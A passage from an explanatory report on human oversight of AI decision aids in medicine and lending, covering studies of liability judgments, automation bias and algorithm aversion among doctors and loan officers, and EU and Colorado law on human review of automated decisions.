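| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The article prints one of the physicians' averages as 60.07, which must mean 6.07 on a scale that ends at 7.)

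In 2020, following the AI's advice raised the rating by 1.22 points, whichever dose the patient received. Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had advised it. Potential jurors thus cared about both, but more about whether the doctor followed the AI. Doctors were clearly safer accepting standard advice. Rejecting unusual advice did not protect them, as the legal scholars had expected it would, and was rated slightly lower than accepting it (4.55 against 5.09).

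Tacconelli and colleagues say that their US results replicate these findings. The pattern is the same, but following the AI added 0.42 points, about a third of the earlier effect, and the standard dose added 0.29. Attitudes to AI may have changed between 2020 and 2023. The newer question also explicitly mentioned whether the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, which may have changed how people answered. Both studies excluded many participants, mostly for failing comprehension or attention checks. In the newer US sample, only 1,202 of 2,291 remained.

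The German physicians were more lenient than the US public, by about two-thirds of a point on average. When the AI had advised the high dose, they rated it as highly as the standard one. If court-appointed experts think the same way, a German doctor who follows unusual AI advice runs little extra risk. But the sample was only 248 physicians from four university hospitals. They may know more about new treatments than most doctors and less about malpractice cases than court-appointed experts.

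These ratings are not enough to conclude that people want doctors to obey AI. Because the treatment always did harm, a doctor who accepted the advice had followed bad advice, while one who rejected it had, as Tobia and colleagues put it, rejected correct advice. Participants may have judged the second doctor harshly because the AI had given him the right answer, as they did with the radiologist who overruled a correct flag. A doctor who rejects bad advice and saves the patient never comes before a jury, so the ratings cannot show whether people would approve of a doctor who overrules an AI when they don't know who was right.

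These ratings are also consistent with Chen and Cui's finding that patients trust a doctor less if he uses AI. Someone may prefer a doctor who works without AI and still think a doctor who has an approved system should take its advice seriously.

### Whom people hold liable in general

Surveys cover the broader question of who should be liable when care involving AI goes wrong. In a US survey published in 2021, 66.0% of the public and 57.3% of physicians said the physician should be. Physicians were more likely than the public to hold the AI's vendor liable (43.8% against 32.9%) and the health-care organisation liable (29.2% against 22.6%). Respondents could choose several parties, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

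Doctors have an interest in sharing liability with vendors, but they also know better than the public how little influence they may have over which software a hospital buys or how much time it gives them to check the results. Holding a doctor alone liable for an error the hospital gave him no real chance to catch would make him a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure he had little control over.

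People in medicine differ widely on who should be liable. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a bad outcome and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. *Medical students and house officers’ perception, attitude and potential barriers* surveyed 1,346 people in Egypt, and 55.3% said the company that created the AI would be liable. A systematic review, *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, found no clear consensus.

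Some of this disagreement may come from the questions, since people asked who will be liable are predicting what courts will do, while people asked who should be liable are giving a moral or political opinion. The surveys also don't specify whether the AI was right or what the doctor did with its advice, which the mock jurors cared about most. Someone who says the physician should be liable may have in mind a doctor who ignored a correct warning or one who trusted a faulty system.

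### The incentive to agree

A doctor who wants to avoid lawsuits has some reason to go along with the AI. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Penn State: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, set out the incentive as a simple model of a doctor who uses an AI that gives no reasons for its conclusions. The AI is right with probability *p*. A doctor who disagrees with a correct AI bears the full cost of the harm, *L*. A doctor who agrees with an AI that turns out to be wrong bears a smaller cost, *s*, because he can share the liability with the manufacturer. The other two outcomes cost him nothing. His expected costs are:

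- agree: (1 − *p*) × *s*
- disagree: *p* × *L*

Agreeing is cheaper whenever *p* is greater than *s* ÷ (*s* + *L*). If the full cost is $100,000 and the doctor would bear half of it after agreeing with a wrong AI, agreeing is cheaper when the AI is right more than a third of the time. Even if he would bear all of it, agreeing is cheaper when the AI is right more than half the time. A doctor who cared only about liability would therefore agree with almost any AI that a hospital might use. Wei and colleagues regard this as a form of *defensive medicine*, in which doctors make choices to avoid lawsuits rather than to help patients.

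The model shows where the incentive comes from, but it ignores the doctor's own reading of the scan and treats all errors alike, although a false alarm is much less likely to lead to a large lawsuit than a missed bleed. We can use the mock jurors' verdicts to make a rough estimate that accounts for both. Suppose a lost lawsuit costs a radiologist $100,000, a false alarm costs him the equivalent of $2,000 in time and complaints, and every patient whose bleed he misses sues. With no AI, he would lose about 56% of these lawsuits, so reporting a bleed is cheaper once he thinks there is at least a 3.4% chance of one. If an AI had flagged the scan, he would lose about 75%, and the threshold would fall to 2.6%.

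He would therefore report somewhat more borderline scans as abnormal than he would on the evidence alone. Baird points out that this causes patients anxiety and leads to further tests. The harm could be greater in a suspected stroke, because a false report of bleeding may keep a patient from getting a drug that would have helped.

The verdicts give a radiologist much less reason to agree with an AI that clears a scan than with one that flags a problem. Participants sided with the patient about as often when the AI had missed the bleed as when there was no AI, so a radiologist who sees something suspicious on a scan the AI has cleared would gain little legal protection by deferring to the AI. He could gain more if the court were told that the AI has a low false omission rate.

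Liability may also affect whether doctors consult an AI. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023) describes a model in which doctors use AI most when they expect it to agree with them, because consulting it about an uncertain case and then rejecting its advice creates evidence against them. Doctors would then be less likely to consult it about the patients with the most uncertain diagnoses, who might benefit most from a second opinion. Like the model by Wei and colleagues, this one is based on assumptions about doctors' aims rather than observations of what doctors have done.

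### Whether doctors respond to it

Doctors worry that AI could expose them to lawsuits. In *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, a survey of British general practitioners, one respondent feared that "a patient will sue me for not doing a million tests that ChatGPT suggested". Physicians interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* were wary of the legal risk of disagreeing with an AI, for instance after it has flagged a patient as a suicide risk. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2021), in *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability*, expect liability to influence whether doctors follow AI advice. None of these papers shows that a doctor has changed a diagnosis because of legal worries.

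The closest test is an earlier experiment by Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. In the first session they had no AI. In the other three they saw results they believed came from an AI. The researchers had written these results and made them wrong for 12 of the X-rays. In one of these sessions, the researchers told the radiologists the AI's results would be deleted, and in another they said the results would be kept, leaving a record of any disagreement.

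| Errors on X-rays where the AI was wrong | No AI | AI results deleted | AI results kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up for a healthy patient (8 X-rays) | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
| No follow-up for a patient with cancer (4 X-rays) | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

The radiologists followed the AI's wrong results slightly more often when they thought those results would be kept on record. The difference was statistically significant for healthy patients (p = 0.03) but not for patients with cancer (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues assume that agreeing with a recorded AI result feels legally safe.

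This is weak evidence that liability affects doctors' decisions. The analysis covered only five radiologists, so the gap for healthy patients amounts to about two of 40 decisions, and the gap for cancer patients to about one of 20. The radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient could sue them. A record can also embarrass a doctor in front of colleagues, apart from any legal risk. Most of the increase in errors appeared even when the radiologists thought the AI's results would be deleted, so fear of a record can explain only a small part of it.

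If a larger study confirmed the effect, hospitals might be tempted to delete AI results to free radiologists from this pressure. Deleting them would also deprive patients of evidence. A patient whose radiologist had dismissed a correct flag without looking again would have a good case, but she might never learn that the AI had flagged anything.

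## How doctors and lenders use and override AI advice

Researchers who track what professionals do with AI advice find that many barely use it, even though a doctor or loan officer who fears a lawsuit has a reason to agree with the AI. They also find that some make mistakes by following it. Both errors matter for *human oversight*, in which a person reviews an AI's output and can change or stop the decision. The reviewer's main power is the *override*, a decision against the AI's recommendation. An override can correct an error or add one, and much depends on whether the reviewer has information the AI lacks.

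### Bankers who hardly used the advice

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Half worked in banking and half in human resources (HR).

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". Each applicant added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job. Each also received a loan of 100 units of play money, worth €4.30. The loan grew to 300 units, and the applicant decided how much to repay. On average, applicants completed 61 sums and repaid 108 units.

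The researchers then trained AI models on these results to predict who would do well. A "generic" AI used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. A "fair" AI left out gender and nationality.

Finally, each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. About a third chose without AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. The AI graded each applicant overall and on every characteristic it used. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

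The professionals followed both AIs equally little. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full report on the experiment, also calculates what the professionals would have achieved by following the AI every time.

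| | Chose alone | Had the generic AI | If they had followed it | Had the fair AI | If they had followed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers: units repaid on a loan of 100 | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| HR staff: sums done by the person hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

The professionals did no better with an AI than without one, and those without one did no better than chance. The bankers with the generic AI gave up about 10 units per loan by not following it.

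That loss is probably overstated. The researchers trained the models on the same applicants the professionals later judged and did not test the models on new ones, which tends to make a model look more accurate than it is. Ten units were also worth only about 43 cents, so a busy banker had little reason to study the grades. The professionals did not learn how their choices or the AI's had turned out, so they could not tell that the advice was worth taking. Some of them complained about the lack of feedback in later interviews.

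Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. But no group received advice from a person, so the professionals may have been reluctant to take any advice, not just an algorithm's.

### What the advice did to women and Italians

Advice that people mostly ignore can still change who gets a loan or a job if it pushes every decision in the same direction. The generic AIs graded men much higher than women and Germans somewhat higher than Italians. Professionals who chose without AI favoured women. According to the conference paper, those with the fair AI favoured neither gender, while those with the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led professionals to discriminate against Italians.

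The full report makes a weaker claim about gender. It finds that both AIs reduced discrimination against men overall, and that the reversal to discrimination against women appeared only among male professionals. Bankers who chose alone did not discriminate by gender, so the original preference for women came from the HR staff. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a biased AI can shift its reviewers' choices, but weaker evidence that it would make a bank discriminate against women in lending.

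The reviewers could have offset the generic AI's bias, because they could see the grade it gave for gender and had read that relying on the AI might make them discriminate. Yet they rated the two AIs about equally fair. In interviews with 13 of them, participants saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. If a bank's rules favour a certain type of borrower, an officer who thinks this way is unlikely to object when the bank's AI does too.

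### Did they override the fair AI to suit themselves?

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals overrode the fair AI to favour applicants who matched their own preferences, but this is hard to reconcile with one of their results. Participants said before the experiment which types of applicant they preferred, and these preferences influenced their choices about equally whether they had the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI.

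In a hypothetical example, professionals who prefer men choose the man in 54% of mixed pairs without an AI, and those who prefer women choose him in 44%. With a fair AI, these figures rise to 57% and 47%. The advice has moved both groups by three points, so the gap between them is still ten points. The gap should have grown if people were using overrides to push their preferences through more effectively, and shrunk if the AI had restrained those preferences.

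The professionals probably kept making many of the choices they would have made anyway. The fair AI failed to remove their bias, but this doesn't show that they reasserted it in response to the AI's advice. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) says more accurately that the fair AI reduced gender bias but did not eliminate the influence of existing human biases.

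The paper also claims that people followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences, but this claim has a similar weakness. Someone who prefers men will agree more often with an AI that favours men even if he never looks at its grades. There is some evidence that shared preferences did increase the AI's influence, because the generic AI shifted male professionals' choices towards men more than it shifted female professionals' choices. For nationality, the full report contradicts itself, stating in one place that the AI changed Italians' choices more and in another that it changed Germans' more.

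The experiment cannot settle the matter because each person chose only once from each pair. To identify an override, researchers need to know what the reviewer thought before seeing the advice.

### Endoscopists who erred in both directions

Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, analysed how 22 endoscopists from four countries judged 96 videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The endoscopists looked for *neoplasia*, tissue that is cancerous or becoming so, with and without an AI that highlighted suspicious areas. Laboratory tests had established the right answer for each video.

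The published figures allow a count of how often the doctors' answers agreed with the AI's in 1,034 decisions.

| The doctor's answer with the AI | The AI was right | The AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 715 correct | 99 incorrect |
| Contradicted the AI | 165 incorrect | 55 correct |

Doctors contradicted the AI 220 times and were right in 55 of those cases, or one in four. In the other 165, which are 16% of the total, they went against correct advice. In 154 of these, the doctor had been wrong without the AI and stayed wrong with it.

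The doctors were right in 69% of cases without the AI and 74% with it, and the AI alone was right in 85%. If the doctors had always followed the AI, they would have avoided 165 errors but made 55 new ones in cases where they were right to contradict it. The net gain would have been 110 cases, or about 11%. Roser and colleagues suggest a gain of about 16%, which leaves out those 55 cases.

The same doctors also relied on the AI too much. They changed their answers 122 times, and in 20 of those changes they gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. They gave up a wrong answer for the AI's correct one 86 times, but they had more chances to do so because the AI was right far more often than it was wrong. Doctors switched in 86 of the 240 cases (36%) where they had been wrong and the AI was right, and in 20 of the 70 cases (29%) where they had been right and the AI was wrong. With so few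 cases, the difference could easily be due to chance. The doctors benefited from the AI mainly because most of its advice was good, and there is little sign that they could tell the good advice from the bad.

Their confidence also did not help them tell whether they were correcting a mistake or making one. On a scale from 0 to 9, it rose by 0.8 points on average when they corrected a mistake and by 1.0 when they made one, though the second rise was not statistically significant. When asked why they had disregarded the AI, they often could not give a specific reason and said that its suggestion "did not feel right".

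(The paper's abstract states that 9% of initially correct diagnoses became incorrect. The actual share is 31 of 710, or about 4%. The 9% is the share of all changes in which a doctor abandoned a correct answer even though the AI agreed with it.)

Roser and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors are especially reluctant to trust the AI. When the AI was right, experts were more likely than others to switch from a right answer to a wrong one, but there were only 11 such changes, and the study's four experts made five of them. These changes are also an odd sign of aversion, because the doctor had already agreed with the AI before seeing its output. Some may just reflect second thoughts on watching a video again.

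More than half of the videos showed neoplasia, a far higher share than doctors see in practice, and all came from one hospital, so the AI might do worse elsewhere. A success rate of one in four may also be acceptable for some overrides. If doctors took tissue samples from spots the AI had cleared, and one in four revealed a cancer, most patients would be glad of the override. Overrides that dismiss a spot the AI has flagged would need to be right much more often. Roser and colleagues do not report the two kinds separately.

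Their figures also show that the AI tended to fail on videos that people found hard, which is a problem for any scheme that relies on doctors to catch an AI's errors. Without the AI, the doctors were right in 73% of the cases that the AI got right, but in only 45% of the cases that it got wrong.

Radiologists can follow wrong advice on easier cases too. In the chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and his colleagues, radiologists showed automation bias by accepting invented AI results that wrongly cleared patients with cancer. When working alone, they had almost always sent these patients for follow-up. A real AI probably makes fewer mistakes that radiologists can easily spot, so they would have fewer chances to catch one, but also fewer chances to be misled on a case they would have got right.

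### Loan officers who changed the AI's terms

A loan officer can talk to the applicant, so she is more likely than an endoscopist watching a video to learn information the AI lacks. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Its AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what interest rate and for how long. A loan officer then interviews the applicant online for about half an hour, makes the final decision and writes down the reasons.

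The researchers analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The officers were more generous than the AI on every term.

| Average terms | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Length (months) | 16.6 | 24.6 |
| Profit per loan (yuan) | 12,109 | 13,153 |

The researchers estimate that the officers' decisions earned the company about 9% more per loan, on average, than the AI's recommendations would have. But the officers' changes lowered the profit on about 43% of loans.

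To estimate what the AI would have earned, Chen and colleagues assume that under its terms borrowers would have drawn money in proportion to their credit limit, and the same share would have defaulted. The officers' advantage comes mainly from lending more, and on these assumptions a bigger loan usually brings more profit. If bigger loans also make default more likely, the officers' contribution is smaller than estimated. Too few borrowers failed to repay the principal for the researchers to test whether overrides affected default, so the study does not show that the officers improved repayment.

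Profit is also a one-sided measure. The company's debt collectors may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates to shame him into paying. A loan that he could not really afford may still count as a successful override if his family pays it back. (On the other hand, borrowers gain directly from the officers' lower interest rates.)

In the study, officers' overrides added more value when their notes contained *soft information*, which is hard to put into a database. Examples include a family's willingness to help, the prospects of the business, or an explanation for a lawsuit. Each kind was associated with a gain of roughly 0.2 to 0.5% of the amount lent.

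Loan officers added less value when they came from the same home town as the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or when distance made it hard to supervise the staff who had prepared the application. These factors were associated with losses of 0.6 to 1.0%. Tiredness also seemed to make officers' decisions worse, judging by those made at peak hours and around public holidays.

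Chen and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion lowered profits. One officer told them that after more than ten years in the job "we have better judgement than the model". But they measured aversion only indirectly. One measure is whether the borrower also owed money to other lenders, because the AI should be better at such complex cases. However, an officer could do badly with those cases just because they are difficult. The other measure is whether officers asked borrowers for facts and figures that the AI had already processed. This is more convincing, because an officer who does this and then changes the terms is probably counting the same evidence twice.

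In July 2024, the company began explicitly judging loan officers on the quality of their loans as well as the number. After that, soft information added more value and conflicts of interest did less damage, but the measures of aversion and tiredness were associated with larger losses. Perhaps officers trusted their own judgment more when they had more to lose from a bad loan, though the study cannot show this.

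Two field experiments provide better evidence of cause, because the researchers changed how the lenders worked. Costello and colleagues gave some lenders a slider to adjust an AI's credit score. The extra discretion lowered credit risk most for private companies without social media accounts. A model presumably has less information about such clients, so one would expect a person to help with them.

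The other experiment, by Tian Lu, studied loan evaluators who already had a highly accurate algorithm. Some of them could also see which factors had driven its recommendation, Lu explains in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Seeing the factors did not make them disagree much more often, but it made them more selective. They overrode the algorithm when the factors seemed to contradict each other, and those overrides tended to improve the decision. They rejected fewer qualified applicants without approving significantly more people who later defaulted. Evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse.

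The university's article presents this as evidence that officers do better when encouraged to question AI. Lu's own account is narrower. He varied whether officers could see the algorithm's reasons, and he attributes the gains to a few well-chosen corrections. He gives no figures in the interview, so it is unclear how large the gains were.

The endoscopists had a similar clue in how long the AI's highlights stayed on the screen. Some lasted more than three seconds, while others flickered. Steady highlights accompanied 82% of the changes that corrected a mistake, but only 38% of the changes that introduced one. A flickering highlight would have given a doctor a reason to doubt the AI in that particular case, which is more useful than distrusting it in general.

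### Wanting to be the one who decides

Some people reject a computer's help for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. In *When Self-Humanization Leads to Algorithm Aversion*, Heßler, Pfeiffer and Hafenbrädl (2022) asked 478 Americans to imagine making small loans to entrepreneurs through a website. Half of them, chosen at random, read about a site where lenders earn interest, and the rest read about one where people lend without interest to help those in need. The researchers expected the charitable lenders to care more about feeling empathy and deciding for themselves, and so to prefer a human adviser.

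The charitable lenders rated both empathy (4.98 against 3.88 on a seven-point scale) and autonomy (5.23 against 4.83) as more important. People who valued either more highly also had a stronger preference for human advice. But the link with empathy disappeared without control variables such as participants' experience with computer advice and their view of what computers can do. The link with autonomy remained, although participants' answers to the questions measuring it were not very consistent with each other.

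The kind of lending made little difference. Preference for a human adviser averaged 4.52 among charitable lenders and 4.21 among the others, a gap that could be due to chance. The participants were online volunteers with no money at stake, so the study offers only tentative evidence about loan officers.

If some loan officers override AI because they want the decision to be their own, their motive is understandable, but it doesn't help them judge the borrower. It may be harmless when people choose which entrepreneur to support with their own savings, but an officer who rejects a good applicant to feel in charge harms that applicant.

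### When an override is justified

A good override usually starts with a fact that the AI did not use. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a case study by the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes how German banks often sort applications with a traffic-light system. Green means approval, red means rejection, and yellow means that the result is unclear and a risk analyst reviews the file. One adviser recalled parents on parental leave whom he would never have expected to get a mortgage. The system registered their low income, but a colleague knew why it was low and that it would probably rise again, and told him to process the application by hand.

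HIIG does not report whether the parents or similar borrowers repaid, so the case shows how a person can add information but not how often this leads to better loans. Most of these banks still use fixed if-then rules rather than AI that learns from data, and HIIG found that some staff did not know which they were working with. It warns that staff with too little technical knowledge may accept a system's recommendations uncritically or question them too much.

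A new fact justifies an override only if it changes the odds enough to change the decision. Suppose a loan earns the bank $1,000 if the borrower repays and costs it $6,000 if she defaults. The bank breaks even when six borrowers repay for every one who defaults, a repayment rate of about 86%. The model gives an applicant on parental leave an 80% chance of repaying, or odds of four to one, so it recommends refusal. She then shows the loan officer a letter from her employer confirming when she will return and at what salary.

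Such a letter raises the odds of repayment from 4:1 to at least 6:1 only if it is at least 1.5 times as common among borrowers who repay as among those who default. If 60% of borrowers who repay could produce one, and only 30% of those who default could, it is twice as common. The odds then rise to 8:1, which means she has about an 89% chance of repaying, and the officer should approve the loan.

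If the applicant has no letter but tells a moving story about her baby, the officer should ask whether people who later default tell equally moving stories. If they do, her story leaves her chance of repaying at 80%. A pay slip that the model has already taken into account also leaves it at 80%, though the officer may feel better informed after reading it.

A reviewer may also override an AI because it has used the facts badly. When Lu's evaluators noticed that the algorithm's reasons conflicted, they learned something about the algorithm without getting any new information about the borrower.

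Some overrides are justified even though they make the prediction less accurate. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw only facts that the generic AI also had, so they had no extra information to add, but they could still have refused to rate a woman lower because of her sex. The researchers' figures imply that a banker who followed the fair AI would have received about five units less per loan than one who followed the generic AI, and it is reasonable to accept that loss to avoid discriminating.

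An override that restores the reviewer's own bias can look like one based on private knowledge. An officer who grew up in the same town as a borrower may know that his family is reliable, or may just want to do him a favour. In the Chinese data, officers with such ties added less value on average, so any useful knowledge they had did not make up for the favouritism. Similarly, a World Bank blog post on US mortgages reports that rejections and interest rates depend partly on which loan officer handles the application, even after allowing for differences between borrowers and loans, and that racial proximity influences how officers use their discretion.

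One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the officer would do the same for a stranger in the same circumstances. If parental leave justifies overlooking a low income, it does so for every parent who can show a date of return. An officer who applies this reasoning only to people from her own town or of her own nationality is not really basing her decisions on parental leave. She may not realise this, so the bank has to compare her decisions across many applicants.

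Reviewers should sometimes be allowed to override the AI without explaining why, because an experienced endoscopist may notice something in the tissue before she can put it into words. But when doctors in the Barrett's study contradicted the AI, they were wrong three times out of four. A doctor who has only a feeling that the AI is mistaken should look again, and give that feeling more weight if her record shows that such feelings have usually been right.

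Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. EDPS (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, rather than a formality. By this definition, one successful override is weak evidence of meaningful oversight, because a loan officer who overrode the model at random would also sometimes be right. An officer's overrides must improve decisions overall, once the bank has weighed the cost of each kind of error.

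Lenders can make only part of that comparison. If an officer approves someone the model would have refused, the bank eventually learns whether the borrower repays, but if she refuses someone the model would have approved, it usually never finds out whether that person would have repaid. Privacy law prevented the Chinese company from even keeping data on the people it rejected. A bank can therefore discover much more easily that an officer is too generous to people she likes than that she is too hard on people she doesn't.

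## What laws on human review assume, and which designs help

In the European Union (EU), and from 2027 in Colorado, people can often demand that a person review a decision a machine has made about them. A bank may therefore have to offer human review even if it finds that its loan officers' overrides do more harm than good. This right does most good if the reviewer can find the machine's mistakes and is willing to correct them, and the laws differ in how far they ensure either.

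### When a credit score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if she explicitly consents, or if a law allows it and protects her in other ways. When the company relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let her ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. (The limits are tighter for decisions that use health data.)

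In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice rejected the way companies had read the word "solely" in Article 22. They had understood the article not to apply as long as a person took the last step, as Noguera explains in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*. The case was about SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay loans. SCHUFA had calculated a woman's score but had not decided on her loan, and the bank had left the final decision to an employee, so both companies could claim that they had made no automated decision.

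The Court ruled that the score was itself a decision, because it considered the term broad enough to cover a calculation of someone's creditworthiness. The calculation was automated, and it affected applicants significantly because a low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The Court also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not, because a bank generally does not know how SCHUFA calculated it.

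A score is therefore a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that this depends on what the bank actually does with low scores. If a bank refuses 98% of applicants with a low score, the score probably counts as a decision. If it refuses 70%, the score may not count, even if the officers approve the other 30% for no good reason. The test depends on how often people depart from the score, whether or not they improve on it. Advice that people rarely follow can also do harm. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment followed their AI so rarely that its grades could hardly count as decisions, yet the biased grades still changed whom they chose.

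In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what a credit agency has to explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's credit too poor. According to the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* adds that the agency has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If the agency claims some of this is a trade secret, an authority or court can see the information and weigh the interests on both sides.

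A list of the debts that the agency counted is far more useful to an applicant than a formula. Nadia, whose bank refused her because its model counted a debt she had already repaid, would have found the mistake in such a list at once.

### Making reviewers aware of automation bias

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's AI Act has rules on how reviewers work. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Developers must also enable reviewers to "remain aware" that they may tend to rely too much on the output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. Under Article 26, the hospital or bank that uses the system must choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

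These duties do not apply yet. The EU reached a political agreement in May 2026 to delay the AI Act (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026), and the new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The earlier date applies to credit scoring, because the Act lists it among uses that affect people's rights. The later date applies to AI in products that safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

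Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They worry that developers will treat the duty as met once they add a warning to the manual. They think the law should demand measures that make automation bias less likely, because Article 14 requires effective oversight and a warning that changes nothing doesn't meet that requirement. The Joint Research Centre's results support this view, since professionals were still influenced by the AI's bias after reading that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

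The Act also puts the duty to raise awareness of automation bias on the developer, who controls only some of its causes. The developer designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the hospital or bank sets the workload, trains the reviewers and decides what happens to those who disagree with the system. If a bank gives an officer 40 seconds per application, she won't have time to open a letter, whatever warning the screen shows. Laux and Ruschemeier think one can read Article 26 as making the bank share the duty, although that article does not mention automation bias.

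A breach would be hard to prove, because a single bad decision can't show that a reviewer relied too much on the AI. She might have made the same mistake alone. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts, who could look for evidence such as time stamps. If the record shows that an officer signed 500 refusals in a day, a court could conclude with little psychological evidence that she did not read them.

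The Act does not mention algorithm aversion. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that developers may therefore prefer designs that make reviewers disagree with the AI too often over ones that make them agree too often. They accept that this could be a deliberate choice to tolerate some human error to keep people in charge. Patients and borrowers would bear part of the harm. The endoscopists who judged videos of Barrett's oesophagus were usually wrong when they contradicted the AI, so a design that encouraged them to contradict it more could easily lead to more missed cancers.

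### Reasons and review in the United States

US federal law entitles a refused borrower to reasons but not to human review. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, has long treated "your score was too low" as an insufficient reason. The CFPB's April 2026 rule on disparate impact did not remove the duty to give reasons, because that duty is in the Act itself.

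Colorado's governor signed a law on 14 May 2026 that adds a right to review from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The law covers lending, among other fields, and applies when a system's output plays more than a trivial part in a decision and affects the result. This threshold is much lower than the EU Court's "draws strongly" test.

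The text of the law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, contains an unusually detailed definition of "meaningful human review". The reviewer must:

- have authority to approve, change or override the decision
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- have training in how to conduct the review
- not default to the system's output
- have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limits and the main factors behind it.

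This definition would help Nadia. Within 30 days of refusing her, the bank would have to describe the model's part in the decision and explain her rights. She could ask it to correct the record of her debt, and the reviewer would have to open the letter, since it is primary evidence. But the bank has to give her a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a bank with thousands of refusals could argue that careful review costs too much. If it gave her no review, she could not sue under the new law. *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, confirms that the attorney general enforces the law and, until 2030, must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

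Patients in Colorado get much less. The rules on explanation and review do not apply to most hospitals and doctors, or to medical devices under federal oversight. A hospital only has to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, and they have no right to a human review when software reads their scans. If software helps decide whether a patient qualifies for discounted care, the hospital must tell her more, including how to ask for a human review where one is available.

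The law also makes developers and the companies that use their systems each liable for their share of the fault, but only in discrimination lawsuits. A developer is liable only if the company used the system as the developer intended. A contract that makes one of them cover liability for the other's discriminatory conduct is void, so a developer cannot use its terms of sale to pass the cost of a biased model to a small lender.

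Suppose a woman wins $20,000, and the court puts 60% of the fault on the lender and 40% on the developer. If the developer is bankrupt, she gets $12,000, unless an older rule makes the lender pay the full amount. The law does not create joint and several liability, which Nguyen and colleagues proposed to protect victims. It also does not let a court shift fault onto the victim unless existing law already allows it, which limits one kind of blame leakage.

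### Three premises behind mandatory review

The argument for requiring a person to review a machine's decisions is roughly this:

1. The reviewer can spot the machine's errors.
2. She has reason to act on the errors she spots.
3. She is the right person to answer for the result.
4. Therefore the law should require her review.

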